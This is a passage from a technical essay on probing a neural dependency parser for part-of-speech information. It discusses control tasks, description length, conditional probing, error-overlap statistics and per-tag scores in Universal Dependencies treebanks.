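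No network can have learned these tags in advance, because they have nothing to do with grammar. A head can only score well by working out which word it is looking at and memorising that word's random tag. The best possible score is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus some lucky guesses on the rest. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on control tags

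Hewitt and Liang trained several heads on ELMo's first BiLSTM layer:

| Head | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The hidden layer of 1,000 units raises accuracy by a tenth of a point on real tags and by more than 21 points on random ones. The larger head could therefore have memorised words when it learned the real tags, but this doesn't prove that it did. With 10 units instead of 1,000, the head keeps nearly all of its accuracy on real tags and loses much of its ability to memorise.

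Training on 4,000 or 400 sentences instead of 39,832 also made the heads more selective, as did some settings of weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Dropout, the usual remedy, didn't consistently increase selectivity.

The heads also made different mistakes. The one with a hidden layer often tagged the middle word of company names such as "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear head mostly tagged it correctly as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger head drew its own distinction by combining two separate clues, the ending "-s" and the signs of a proper name. Pimentel and colleagues interpret the same example differently. They argue that the linear head probably gives more misleading results on the whole, since the larger head was slightly more accurate overall.

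Selectivity can also distinguish networks whose heads have similar accuracy. A linear head on ELMo's second layer was barely more accurate than one on the untrained BiLSTM (96.6% against 96.3%), but its selectivity was 31.4 against 20.6. Word identity was harder to recover from ELMo's second layer, so the head must have relied more on something ELMo had learned. The same could be true of a parser whose head is no more accurate than one on an untrained network, and control tasks would help to check this.

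### What the one-epoch limit prevents

The one-epoch limit is meant to stop the heads from learning much by themselves. It is a form of early stopping, which Hewitt and Liang tested by cutting training from 100,000 updates (about 40 epochs) to as few as 1,500 (about 0.6 of an epoch). Selectivity on part-of-speech tags hardly changed, apparently because common words occur often enough in a single pass through a large treebank for a large head to memorise them.

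But 1,500 updates are about twice the 767 that the Korean head received in 2021, and over 100 times the 14 that the Tamil head received. Hewitt and Liang's experiment doesn't cover training that short. Their finding about small training sets is more relevant, because the smallest set they tried had 400 sentences, the same number as the Tamil training set. If the 2021 heads memorised little, it was probably because the treebanks were small rather than because of the one-epoch rule, and this protection was much weaker in Korean, which had 23,010 sentences. The low Tamil score is therefore the least likely to have been raised much by memorised words, and also the most likely to have been lowered by an undertrained head.

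Stopping training early can also make a probe worse. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, trained probes on multilingual BERT in English, French and Spanish, with more than 10,000 combinations of settings. Stopping before 24,000 updates, about four epochs, could lower selectivity and a related measure of probe quality. Training beyond that made little difference.

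Training a probe for one epoch can work well if the same probe is also trained on an untrained network. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) trained probes for one epoch on about 116,000 English examples, using the transformer language model GPT-2 and a copy with randomly reset weights. A two-layer head got 94.0% of tags right on GPT-2 and 47.9% on the random copy, while a linear head got 89.6% and 38.8%. These gaps are far wider than the three points in Zhang and Bowman's experiment with full data. The short training may be one reason, but the networks also differ, so the result doesn't show what an untrained copy of the 2021 parser would score.

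The safest design for a repeat of the 2021 study would use a head that is linear or has a very small hidden layer, and train it the same way on the parser and on its untrained copy. Training could still be limited to one epoch, but that limit can't replace either precaution.

### An objection from information theory

Pimentel and colleagues think that restricting the head is a mistake. In their view, a probe should estimate the mutual information between tags T and hidden states R, which is the amount by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about T:

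I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the hidden state, and H(T | R) is what remains afterwards. A real classifier q is never perfect, so its loss H_q(T | R) is at least as large as H(T | R). This gives a lower bound:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

A better classifier brings the bound closer to the true value. On this view, a researcher should always use the most accurate head available, and choosing a weaker one for its selectivity only makes the estimate worse.

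They have two complaints about control tasks. First, random tags remove ambiguity. A word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb, always gets the same control tag, so a lookup table solves the task perfectly. Second, they see no reason to penalise memorising, because learning a language's vocabulary is largely memorisation.

Their most far-reaching argument rests on the data-processing inequality, a theorem which states that processing data can't add information to it. A parser computes its hidden states from the sentence S alone, so

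I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R)

If no two sentences produce the same vectors, the original sentence can in principle be recovered from its vectors, so the vectors contain as much information about word classes as the text does. The same is true of an untrained copy of the parser with random weights. A perfect probe would therefore measure only how predictable tags are from sentences, which is a fact about the language.

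The argument is sound, but its own experiments show what it leaves out. Pimentel and colleagues replaced the control task with a control function c, which strips the context from a hidden state and leaves a vector for the word alone. They then measured the gain from context:

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

In theory the gain can't be negative, but the paper's estimates comparing multilingual BERT with fastText vectors were negative in six of 11 languages, down to −0.13 bits in Turkish. BERT's vectors must have contained the information, but even strong classifiers couldn't fully extract it from the available data. The paper concludes that future work should study how easily information can be extracted.

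The probe can test whether training on trees makes word classes easier to extract from the parser than from its input. This is a better question than whether the parser contains information about word classes, which has the same answer for a random network. What counts as "easier" depends partly on the limits set on the tagging head's size and training data.

Zhu and Rudzicz defend the distinction between what a network encodes and what a probe learns. They write the probe's loss as

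loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

where the last term measures how far the probe's predictions q are from the true probabilities p. The loss can be low because the hidden states are informative or because the probe has learned the task well, and these are separate terms.

They also argue that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent ways to choose a probe, but the evidence for this is weak. When they ranked their probes by both criteria, the rank correlations were only 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 would mean the same order. They defend these figures by noting that accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same criterion correlated just as weakly. Their derivation also assumes that control tags are independent of the hidden states, but a word's control tag depends on the word, which the hidden states usually reveal.

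In Li and colleagues' results, the same two-layer head got 69.6% on a control task with GPT-2 and 45.7% with the random copy. Accuracy on control tags therefore depends on the network as well as the head, so selectivity can't isolate the head's own contribution.

### Description length: counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, kept the large heads and changed the measure. Imagine that a sender has the hidden states and the tags, a receiver has only the hidden states, and the sender must transmit the tags in as few bits as possible. With K possible tags and no learning, N tags cost N log₂ K bits. If both sides share a classifier p, the cost falls to

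L = −Σᵢ log₂ p(tᵢ | hᵢ)

which is the cross-entropy loss in bits, added up over all words. But the receiver also needs the classifier, and a classifier that has memorised thousands of words is expensive to transmit.

Online coding charges for this without ever sending the classifier. The sender transmits a first small portion of the tags at full price. Both sides then train the same classifier on that portion, use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything so far, and continue to the end. If the portions end at words n₁ < n₂ < … < N, and pₖ is the classifier trained on the first nₖ words, the total is

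L_online = n₁ log₂ K − Σₖ Σᵢ log₂ pₖ(tᵢ | hᵢ), with i running from nₖ + 1 to nₖ₊₁

The fewer examples a head needs to learn the tags, the shorter its code. Variational coding, the other method Voita and Titov tried, counts the weights directly in the code length and removes units the classifier doesn't need.

On ELMo's first BiLSTM layer, a large head got 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on control tags. The code lengths were much further apart, at 85 and 470 kilobits with variational coding and 96 and 515 with online coding. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, the head was more accurate on control tags than on real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), though the control tags still took a longer code. Of 10 heads of different sizes and depths tested on these vectors, eight were more accurate on control tags, but none gave them a shorter code.

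Code length also distinguishes trained networks from untrained ones. In another experiment, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's word vectors and replaced the layers above with random ones. Accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. With the word vectors alone, the code was 462 kilobits long. ELMo's first layer therefore saved 270 kilobits over its word vectors, of which 168 came from random mixing of the context and 102 from training.

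For the parser, an online code would remove the need to choose one epoch, because the head could train at each stage until it stopped improving. A head that needed many examples would have a longer total code length. The published schedule starts with 0.1% of the data, which is six words in Tamil, so the first stage would need to be larger.

### Conditional probing: what the parser adds to its input

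A parser has no reason to preserve everything about a word. Suppose its hidden states lost the obvious fact that "the" is a determiner but recorded which "can" is a noun. A head on these states might score below a head on the input vectors, and the parser would seem to know less about word classes than its own input. Subtracting one accuracy from the other,

accuracy(hᵢ) − accuracy(xᵢ)

would hide what the parser had contributed.

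Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the input vector to both heads. One head receives the input vector xᵢ and the hidden state hᵢ, and the other receives xᵢ and a row of zeros:

accuracy([xᵢ ; hᵢ]) − accuracy([xᵢ ; 0])

The hidden state now only has to supply what the input lacks. If the researcher measures loss instead of accuracy, the difference estimates a quantity that Hewitt and colleagues call conditional V-information. For a chosen family V of classifiers, such as all linear ones, the remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach:

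H_V(T | R) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(t | r)

I_V(h → T | x) = H_V(T | x) − H_V(T | x, h)

The restriction to V is also their answer to Pimentel and colleagues. Mutual information places no limit on the work needed to extract an answer, so an encrypted document has as much information about its topic as the readable version, even though a reader without the key can use only the readable one. V-information can increase when a network does some of the extraction, because a simple classifier can then find what it couldn't before.

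Hewitt and colleagues compared plain subtraction with conditional probing on ELMo, using the 17 UPOS tags. By plain subtraction, the first layer gave 0.20 bits more information about the tags than the input vectors did, and the second gave 0.16 bits more. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the second layer's apparent disadvantage came from information already in the input. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer, plain subtraction suggested that information about word classes fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the part not available from the input lasts much deeper into the network.

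In the 2021 set-up, xᵢ would be the fastText vector joined to the character vector. The test would still need an untrained copy of the parser, because a random BiLSTM also adds context to the input. Training would account only for the accuracy that the trained parser's hidden states added beyond those of the untrained copy.

### Newer versions of these controls

Researchers now use these controls mostly on language models. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (Aduah and Meyer, 2025) built a control task for part-of-speech tags in six African languages and tested seven models with a head of 50 hidden units. Selectivity was positive at every layer in five of the languages but not in Igbo, even though the raw accuracies were generally quite high. A study of 11 languages that reports only raw accuracy could miss a similar exception.

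*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) applies control tasks to UPOS tags in an English UD treebank and extends them to probes that predict numbers. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) study Llama-3-8B, a large language model, using random tags for each word and a baseline of context-free vectors. Their linear probes read the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. They conclude that memorising words can't fully explain how well the probes recover UPOS tags.

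Random labels are a good control only if a probe could learn them through the suspected shortcut. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the inner workings of AI systems, describes a control task simply as one that "assigns random labels to inputs". *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffles a three-way label among all examples, and accuracy drops to 33%, which is chance. Any probe, however large, should drop to chance on new data in that test, because shuffled labels leave no pattern to carry over. The test therefore can't detect a head that memorises words, but Hewitt and Liang's tags can, because every occurrence of a word has the same tag.

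*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls designed for a different shortcut. Its probes predict success or failure from a language model's hidden states, and a probe could do well just by identifying a state's position in the text. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another keeps each position's real success rate but shuffles the success and failure labels among the states at that position.

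The second design would suit word classes too. Each word would keep its own mix of tags, but they would be assigned at random to its occurrences. "Can" would still be mostly AUX and sometimes NOUN. A head could learn only each word's most common tag, not anything useful about context, so at best it would score about as well as lookup. How much better it scores on the real tags would then measure what it gets from context. This would also answer Pimentel and colleagues' objection that control tasks remove ambiguity.

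In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reverse the probe by predicting the hidden states from known features of each word. They then leave out one group of features and measure how much worse the prediction becomes. For BERT, leaving out the grammatical features made it worse even with fastText vectors still included, so grammar explained something that the vectors did not. Leaving out the fastText vectors worsened the prediction more. The grammatical features include relations and positions in the tree as well as word classes, so the result isn't about word classes alone. To isolate word classes in the parser, a researcher could leave out only the UPOS tags.

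### Which comparison answers which doubt

These controls aren't interchangeable. Truong (2026) notes in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* that selectivity addresses memorisation, while description length addresses the effort a probe needs. The comparisons below can't show that the parser uses word classes, because that requires experiments that remove word-class information.

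| Doubt about the parser's 87.7% | Comparison that addresses it | Part of the 2021 study? |
|---|---|---|
| Can a new head recover tags in one epoch at all? | Retrained-head tagger | Yes, 93.7% on average |
| Would the word alone be enough? | Word-lookup baseline, or a head on the input vectors | No |
| Did training on trees make tags easier to read? | Untrained-network baseline with the same fastText vectors and the same training for the head | No |
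| Could the head have memorised the words? | Control task and selectivity | No |
| Does the result depend on the size of the head or the length of its training? | Description length | No |
| Do the hidden states add anything to the input? | Conditional probing, on the parser and on an untrained copy | No |
| Does the head get anything from context? | Real tags against tags shuffled among occurrences of the same word | No |

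## Comparing the probe's errors with a tagger's errors

Total accuracy shows how many words a system mistags, but not which ones. Suppose a tagger and a parser's tagging head each mistag five words in 100, so both are 95% accurate. If they mistag the same five words, the tagger's output adds no information the parser lacks. If they mistag different words, the tagger is right wherever the tagging head is wrong, so the tagger's output should be useful to the parser. Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez therefore compared the two systems word by word.

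Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, argued for such comparisons in vision research. They checked whether image-recognition networks and people misjudge the same pictures. The networks' errors were very consistent with one another, but on two of the three sets of altered images they matched people's errors hardly more than chance would predict. Geirhos and colleagues treat shared errors as necessary but not sufficient for two systems to work in a similar way, because different methods can produce the same output.

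### How much overlap chance would produce

Across the 11 test sets, which hold 171,373 words, the ordinary taggers made 8,637 errors and the parsers' tagging heads made 18,426. On average, 38% of a tagger's errors did not occur with the parser, so the parser shared the other 62%. Applying that average to the pooled counts gives roughly this picture:

| | Parser's head right | Parser's head wrong |
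|---|---|---|
| Tagger right | 149,650 | 13,080 |
| Tagger wrong | 3,290 | 5,350 |

Some of this overlap would occur by luck. If the two systems' errors were independent, the parser's head would be wrong on the tagger's errors exactly as often as on any other words. The calculation has to be done separately for each treebank, because some languages are harder than others for both systems. In Vietnamese the tagger made 1,452 errors and the parser's head got 16.6% of all words wrong, so chance predicts 1,452 × 0.166 ≈ 241 shared errors. In Japanese it predicts 269 × 0.072 ≈ 19. In general,

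expected shared errors = Σₖ (tagger errors in treebank k) × (parser's error rate in treebank k)

The 11 products add up to 1,042, or 12% of the tagger's errors. The observed 62% is about five times that.

A common way to put this on a single scale is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two systems agree on a word here if both are right or both are wrong. κ corrects this agreement for chance, and is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same words. The correction is needed because raw agreement depends mostly on accuracy. The tagger and the parser's head agree on about 90.5% of words, but as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out, two independent systems that are each 95% accurate would agree just as often. For the accuracies in the 2021 study, chance agreement is about 85%, and κ is about 0.35.

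That figure looks low partly because the parser's head makes more than twice as many errors as the tagger. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) stress in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that unequal accuracies limit how high κ can be. Here, even if the parser's head had mistagged every word the tagger mistagged, κ would be only 0.61. They also offer a more concrete interpretation, in which one system copies the other's result (right or wrong) on some share of the items and is independent on the rest. By their formula, the overlap in the 2021 study matches what we would expect if the parser's head copied the tagger on 54% of words.

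The study's definition of a shared error isn't entirely clear. The phrase "specific error occurrences" could mean that both systems mistagged the same word or, more strictly, that both gave it the same wrong tag. If the study used the stricter definition, the parser's tagging head was wrong on more than 62% of the words the tagger missed.

### Any two taggers share errors

Two taggers can easily share more errors than chance predicts, because some words are hard for any tagger. *Improving Data Driven Wordclass Tagging by System Combination* reports a test of four taggers on one English corpus. All four were right on 92.49% of words, so none can have had an error rate above 7.51%. If their errors had been independent, all four would have been wrong on at most 0.003% of words, but they were all wrong on 0.78%.

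In *Classifier Combination for Improved Lexical Disambiguation* (1998), Brill and Wu measured the same quantity as the 38% and called it the "complementary rate". They ran four taggers on 265,000 words of the *Wall Street Journal*. The most accurate was a maximum-entropy tagger, which weighs many clues about a word and its neighbours. The others were a trigram tagger, which relies on sequences of three tags; a transformation-based tagger, which starts from each word's most likely tag and corrects it by rules; and a word-lookup tagger with some hand-written rules for unseen words. The table compares their results with those of 2021. The last column gives the share of the first system's errors that the second also made.

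| First system | Second system | Errors by the second for each error by the first | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tagger (2021) | Parser's tagging head | 2.1 | 62% |
| Maximum-entropy tagger | Word lookup | 2.1 | 65% |
| Maximum-entropy tagger | Trigram tagger | 1.1 | 67% |
| Maximum-entropy tagger | Transformation-based tagger | 1.1 | 62% |

Word lookup ignores context and makes 2.1 times as many errors as the best tagger, the same ratio as the 2021 parser's tagging head, yet it shares slightly more of the best tagger's errors. An overlap of 62% is therefore not evidence that a system has learned anything about grammar beyond each word's usual class. The comparison is rough, since Brill and Wu used one language, a finer tag set and much older taggers. Adding a word-lookup baseline to the 2021 study, which lacks one, would settle the question.

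Some of the shared errors may come from inconsistent annotation in the corpus. *On the Evaluation and Comparison of Taggers* points out that "chief executive officer" is tagged in the *Wall Street Journal* corpus once as noun, adjective, noun and once as adjective, noun, noun. A system that tags the phrase the same way both times will be marked wrong at least once, and two such systems may well be marked wrong in the same place.

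UD has the same problem. Wisniewski and Yvon (2019), in *How Bad are PoS Taggers in Cross-Corpora Settings?*, searched six English UD treebanks for sequences of three or more words that occur in more than one sentence. Between 8.5% and 11.8% of these sequences had different tags in different places. Some were ambiguous, but others were tagged inconsistently. For example, the first word of a repeated privacy notice, "Notice", is NOUN in one copy and PROPN in another. When they compared two of the treebanks by hand, most of the systematic differences were between nouns and proper nouns, auxiliaries and verbs, or adjectives and verbs.

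Such inconsistencies can produce many errors. Wisniewski and Yvon trained a tagger on one French treebank and tested it on another, and its error rate fell from 6.78% to 5.11% after they corrected almost 2,000 tags by hand. The effect is probably smaller when the training and test sentences come from the same treebank, as they did in 2021. Gold trees can also be disputed. In *THIVLVC* (2026), two annotators judged cases where a Latin parser disagreed with the gold annotation. When both preferred the same analysis, they chose the parser's 89 times and the gold one 78 times.

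### The missing yardstick

The right baseline for the 62% overlap is the overlap between two ordinary taggers that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the training data. Those taggers would share many errors because both would face the same hard words and the same annotation mistakes. If they shared 65% of their errors, the parser's head would resemble a tagger nearly as closely as a second tagger does. If they shared 90%, the head would be getting rather different words wrong. The 2021 study doesn't report the overlap between two such taggers.

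Two taggers trained from different seeds would surely not share all of their errors, but it is hard to guess how many they would share, because retrained networks differ more than their accuracies suggest. *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference* (2017) found that changing only the seed changes the results of LSTM networks on five labelling tasks, including part-of-speech tagging. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), retrained copies of an image classifier disagreed with one another, and more often on images they got wrong. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) found that, across nine chemistry datasets, two models trained on different random samples of the same data differed by 1.3 to 4.2 points in accuracy but disagreed on 8 to 22% of individual predictions.

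Systems that seem unrelated can also make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two language models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors.

Ideally the second tagger would also be as inaccurate as the parser's tagging head, since a system that makes more errors will share more of the first tagger's errors by chance. Stopping the second tagger's training early would achieve this. The retrained-head tagger is a worse comparison because it has the same hidden states as the original tagger and would probably share too many of the original's errors.

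### Error rates by group

Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez also counted errors separately for words whose gold tag belongs to an open class, a closed class or neither. The percentages are calculated from their counts.

| Group of the gold tag | Words | Tagger's errors | Parser's errors | Tagger's errors ÷ parser's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 101,965 | 6,434 (6.3%) | 15,181 (14.9%) | 0.42 |
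| Closed | 46,362 | 1,867 (4.0%) | 2,816 (6.1%) | 0.66 |
| Other | 23,046 | 336 (1.5%) | 429 (1.9%) | 0.78 |
| All | 171,373 | 8,637 (5.0%) | 18,426 (10.8%) | 0.47 |

Open-class words account for 89% of the extra errors the parsers' tagging heads make. Both systems have higher error rates on these words, but this explains very little of the overlap between their errors. Repeating the chance calculation by word group instead of by treebank predicts that 12.5% of the tagger's errors would be shared, hardly more than before.

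The paper infers from the last column that parsers perhaps tend to learn the more "syntactically fixed" word types better than the open ones. The "other" group is weak support for this, because most of its words are punctuation marks, which both systems tag almost perfectly. The scores on individual closed-class tags are a better test.

### Scores tag by tag

The paper gives an F1 score for each tag. F1 combines precision (the share of words given a tag that really have it) with recall (the share of words with the tag that receive it):

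F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a text has 80 pronouns and a system labels 100 words as PRON, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 60%, its recall is 75%, and its F1 is 66.7.

| Group | Tag | Tagger | Parser's head | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | VERB | 94.8 | 94.1 | 0.8 |
| | NOUN | 95.5 | 94.6 | 0.9 |
| | ADV | 93.9 | 90.0 | 4.0 |
| | ADJ | 88.0 | 75.0 | 13.0 |
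| | PROPN | 90.2 | 57.5 | 32.7 |
| | INTJ | 40.9 | 0.0 | 40.9 |
| Closed | SCONJ | 93.2 | 91.2 | 1.9 |
| | CCONJ | 96.3 | 94.3 | 2.0 |
| | AUX | 96.4 | 93.7 | 2.7 |
| | ADP | 97.8 | 94.1 | 3.6 |
| | DET | 94.7 | 86.9 | 7.9 |
| | PART | 90.5 | 76.9 | 13.6 |
| | NUM | 94.0 | 78.1 | 15.8 |
| | PRON | 96.3 | 72.5 | 23.9 |
| Other | PUNCT | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| | X | 76.4 | 54.5 | 21.9 |
| | SYM | 97.8 | 0.0 | 97.8 |

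Parsers may lose distinctions that make little difference to the tree. The paper suggests this for proper nouns, which fill much the same roles as common nouns. This explanation is more promising than a split between open and closed classes, which doesn't fit the scores. Nouns and verbs are the two largest open classes, and the parser's head is within a point of the tagger on both. Pronouns are a closed class with few members and are easy for a tagger, but the parser's head loses 23.9 points on them. It loses almost 16 on numerals. It loses under 4 points on four closed classes and between 7.9 and 23.9 on the other four, so the closed classes divide about as sharply as the open ones.

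The low error rate for closed classes as a group is compatible with the poor scores for PRON and NUM. The group table sorts errors by gold tag, so a noun that the head wrongly tags as a pronoun counts as an open-class error, even though it lowers the F1 of PRON. The paper doesn't report precision and recall separately, so readers can't tell how much of the loss comes from such errors and how much from pronouns and numerals that the head missed. Readers can't work this out by combining the two tables either, because the word counts for the single tags add up to only about 158,400, some 13,000 short of the total.

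The zeros for INTJ and SYM deserve less weight. Together, the test sets contain only about 100 interjections and about 200 symbols, so the heads may have been undertrained on them. Even the ordinary tagger does badly on interjections. It tags symbols easily, though, so the parser's zero on symbols is more likely due to the short training than to symbols being hard to tag.

### What the tagger gets wrong

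The paper lists the five most frequent confusions of the ordinary tagger in each treebank, 55 in all. NOUN is involved in 41 of them. This is partly because nouns are so common, and the tagger's F1 on them is still 95.5. When it does go wrong on a noun, the other tag is usually PROPN or ADJ:

| Confusion, in either direction | Places among the 55 | Treebanks | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOUN and PROPN | 15 | 9 | 1,350 |
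| NOUN and ADJ | 14 | 8 | 866 |
| NOUN and VERB | 8 | 6 | 557 |
| VERB and AUX | 6 | 5 | 363 |

The error counts are minimums, since they leave out treebanks where a confusion didn't reach the top five. Confusing nouns with proper nouns accounts for at least 16% of all the tagger's errors. Wisniewski and Yvon found annotators inconsistent on this distinction, among others, and the parser's tagging head is particularly bad at recognising proper nouns. Many of the errors shared by the parser's head and the tagger may therefore be confusions between nouns and proper nouns, although the paper doesn't break the overlap down by tag. Pronouns appear in only two of the 55 confusions and numerals in none, so the tagger mostly doesn't share the parser's trouble with these classes.

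### Unseen words and surprising tags

In every treebank, the words the tagger got wrong were considerably more likely than words in general to be absent from the training data. For an unseen word, a tagger has to rely on spelling, context and the pre-trained word vector.

The mistagged words also tended to have tags that are unusual for their position. Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez measured this with surprisal, which is low for a predictable tag and high for an unlikely one. The surprisal of tag θₙ in context cₙ, in bits, and its mean over N words are

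I(θₙ) = −log₂ p(θₙ | cₙ)

⟨I⟩ = (1/N) Σₙ I(θₙ)

They used two contexts. The first is the tags of the two preceding words, (θₙ₋₂, θₙ₋₁). The second is the governor's tag and the word's relation to its governor, (θ_gov, relation).

In "Mary can open the can" and "Mary can visit the Vatican", the last word follows a verb and a determiner. If a treebank has 640 words in that position, of which 320 are nouns and 10 are proper nouns, the noun "can" has a surprisal of −log₂(320/640) = 1 bit and the proper noun "Vatican" has −log₂(10/640) = 6 bits. Both words are also objects of a verb. If 80 of 640 such objects are proper nouns, "Vatican" has a surprisal of −log₂(80/640) = 3 bits in that context. Ten words, nine with a surprisal of 1 bit and one with 6, have a mean surprisal of 1.5 bits. If the tagger mistags the 6-bit word and one of the others, the mean for its errors is 3.5 bits.

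In every treebank, mean surprisal was substantially higher for the tagger's errors than for all words, whichever context was used. The difference was more pronounced with the governor and relation, and the paper suggests that taggers struggle more where the syntactic structure is uncommon. But the rarity of some tags could also produce much of the difference without any unusual structure, because rare tags have high surprisal in most contexts and a tagger has seen them least. Annotation mistakes would have the same effect. If an annotator accidentally marks a common noun as PROPN, the tag is surprising for its place in the tree, and a tagger that correctly predicts NOUN is counted as wrong.

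The analysis covers only the ordinary tagger's errors. Calculating surprisal separately for the errors the parser also makes and the ones it avoids would show whether the parser handles unusual structures better than the tagger, as one might expect of a network trained on trees.

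## Why a parser keeps some word classes and loses others

The parsers in the 2021 study learned from dependency trees, presumably without word-class tags. But every link in a tree is labelled with a relation, and many UD relations belong to a single word class. A punctuation link (punct) implies the tag PUNCT, and an auxiliary link (aux) implies AUX. Links to determiners (det), numeric modifiers (nummod) and adjectival modifiers (amod) almost always mean the tag is DET, NUM or ADJ, respectively. The relation labels therefore gave the parsers much of the information that the tagging heads recovered.

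This overlap is part of UD's design. *Universal Dependencies v2* (2020) gives a noun's modifiers separate relations, among them det, amod, nummod and nmod (a noun that modifies another noun), which differ mainly in the modifier's word class. UD also separates adverbials that are adverbs (advmod) from those that are noun phrases (obl). In "she left early", "early" is an advmod, while in "she left on Monday", "Monday" is an obl. To choose between these two labels, a parser must tell adverbs from nouns.

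UD also runs a program, the validator, that checks treebanks for forbidden combinations. Universal Dependencies' *UD Validation since release 2.5* sorts the checks into levels, and level 3 includes rules about which tags can go with which relations. New treebanks must pass every required test, but older ones can stay in the collection without passing tests added later. Some treebanks in the 2021 study may therefore have occasionally broken the rules.

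According to Universal Dependencies' *Validation*, the validator accepts auxiliaries and copulas (linking verbs such as "be") only if their dictionary forms are on a documented list. An older copy of its code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, allows 14 auxiliaries in English and one each in Vietnamese and Indonesian. A parser can therefore recognise most auxiliaries from their spelling as well as their place in the tree. Copulas are less predictable because they can be pronouns in some languages, according to a comment in the code.

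### How far the relation alone would go

In version 2.10 of English PUD, a UD treebank of 1,000 sentences from news and Wikipedia, some relations predict a word's tag well. Every word attached as punct, aux, det or nummod has the expected tag, as do 91% of the words attached as amod. Most of the exceptions are verb forms, like "falling" in "falling prices".

Suppose a program saw only each word's gold relation, not the word itself, and chose the tag that most often goes with that relation. It would tag 81.6% of the treebank's 21,176 words correctly. Its success would vary enormously from tag to tag:

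| Tag | Words in English PUD | Correct from the relation alone |
|---|---|---|
| PUNCT | 2,451 | 100% |
| CCONJ | 576 | 100% |
| ADP | 2,493 | 99% |
| DET | 2,086 | 99% |
| AUX | 1,014 | 99% |
| SCONJ | 290 | 97% |
| NOUN | 4,036 | 93% |
| ADV | 848 | 91% |
| VERB | 2,150 | 85% |
| ADJ | 1,530 | 80% |
| NUM | 455 | 56% |
| PRON | 1,021 | 31% |
| PROPN | 1,741 | 17% |
| PART | 426 | 0% |
| SYM | 42 | 0% |
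| X | 16 | 0% |

The parsers' tagging heads lost more than 10 points of F1 against the ordinary taggers on the last seven tags in the table, from ADJ down, and less than 8 on the other nine. (They also did badly on INTJ, but English PUD has only one interjection.) English isn't one of the 11 languages, and the table uses gold relations instead of a parser's own, so its match with these scores could be partly luck. Still, the table fits them much better than the split between open and closed classes does.

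Numerals can be hard to tag even though nummod always means NUM, because only 56% of the numerals in the table are attached as nummod. Most of the others have relations typical of nouns, as years and dates often do. Symbols are an extreme case because no relation in English PUD belongs mainly to them. A tagging head that used only the relation would never predict SYM, however long it trained, so the parsers' score of zero on symbols may not be entirely due to short training.

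### The missing comparison

A parser's relation component uses the same hidden states as the new tagging head. When the head correctly tags "the" as DET, it may just be picking up the relation the parser is about to predict. In that case the result adds little, because LAS already showed that the parser can label determiners.

Testing this requires a baseline that the 2021 study doesn't include. The researcher would run the complete parser, take the relation r̂ᵢ that it predicts for each word, and look up the most common tag for that relation in the training data:

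t̂ᵢ = the tag t with the highest count(t, r̂ᵢ)

If the tagging head did no better than this on a given tag, the result would be no evidence that the hidden states contain anything about that class beyond the relation. If it did much better, the hidden states would have to contain distinctions that the relation doesn't express.

"Mary can open the can" shows how the relation baseline differs from word lookup. A program that sees only the relations would mistag only "Mary", labeling it NOUN because common nouns are the most frequent kind of subject. Word lookup would probably mistag only the second "can". A hidden state can combine both kinds of information, so the test should compare the head with each baseline and with the two combined.

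A stricter baseline would use more of the predicted tree. The relation conj, which links "tea" to "coffee" in "coffee and tea", says little about word class because nouns, verbs and adjectives can all be joined this way. But if the word also has a determiner attached to it, it is almost certainly a noun. Conditional probing could then measure what the hidden states add, with rᵢ standing for the predicted relations of the word, its governor and its dependents:

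accuracy([rᵢ ; hᵢ]) − accuracy([rᵢ ; 0])

In *What's Going On in Neural Constituency Parsers?*, Gaddy, Stern and Klein (2018) ran a similar test on a constituency parser, which groups words into nested phrases instead of linking them. They froze the parser and trained a new scoring network to take a phrase's vector and predict the label of the larger phrase around it. The network got 92.3% of these labels right. Guessing from the phrase's own label, which the parser had learned to predict, would get at most 43.3%, so the vectors held much more information than the parser's output for the phrase.

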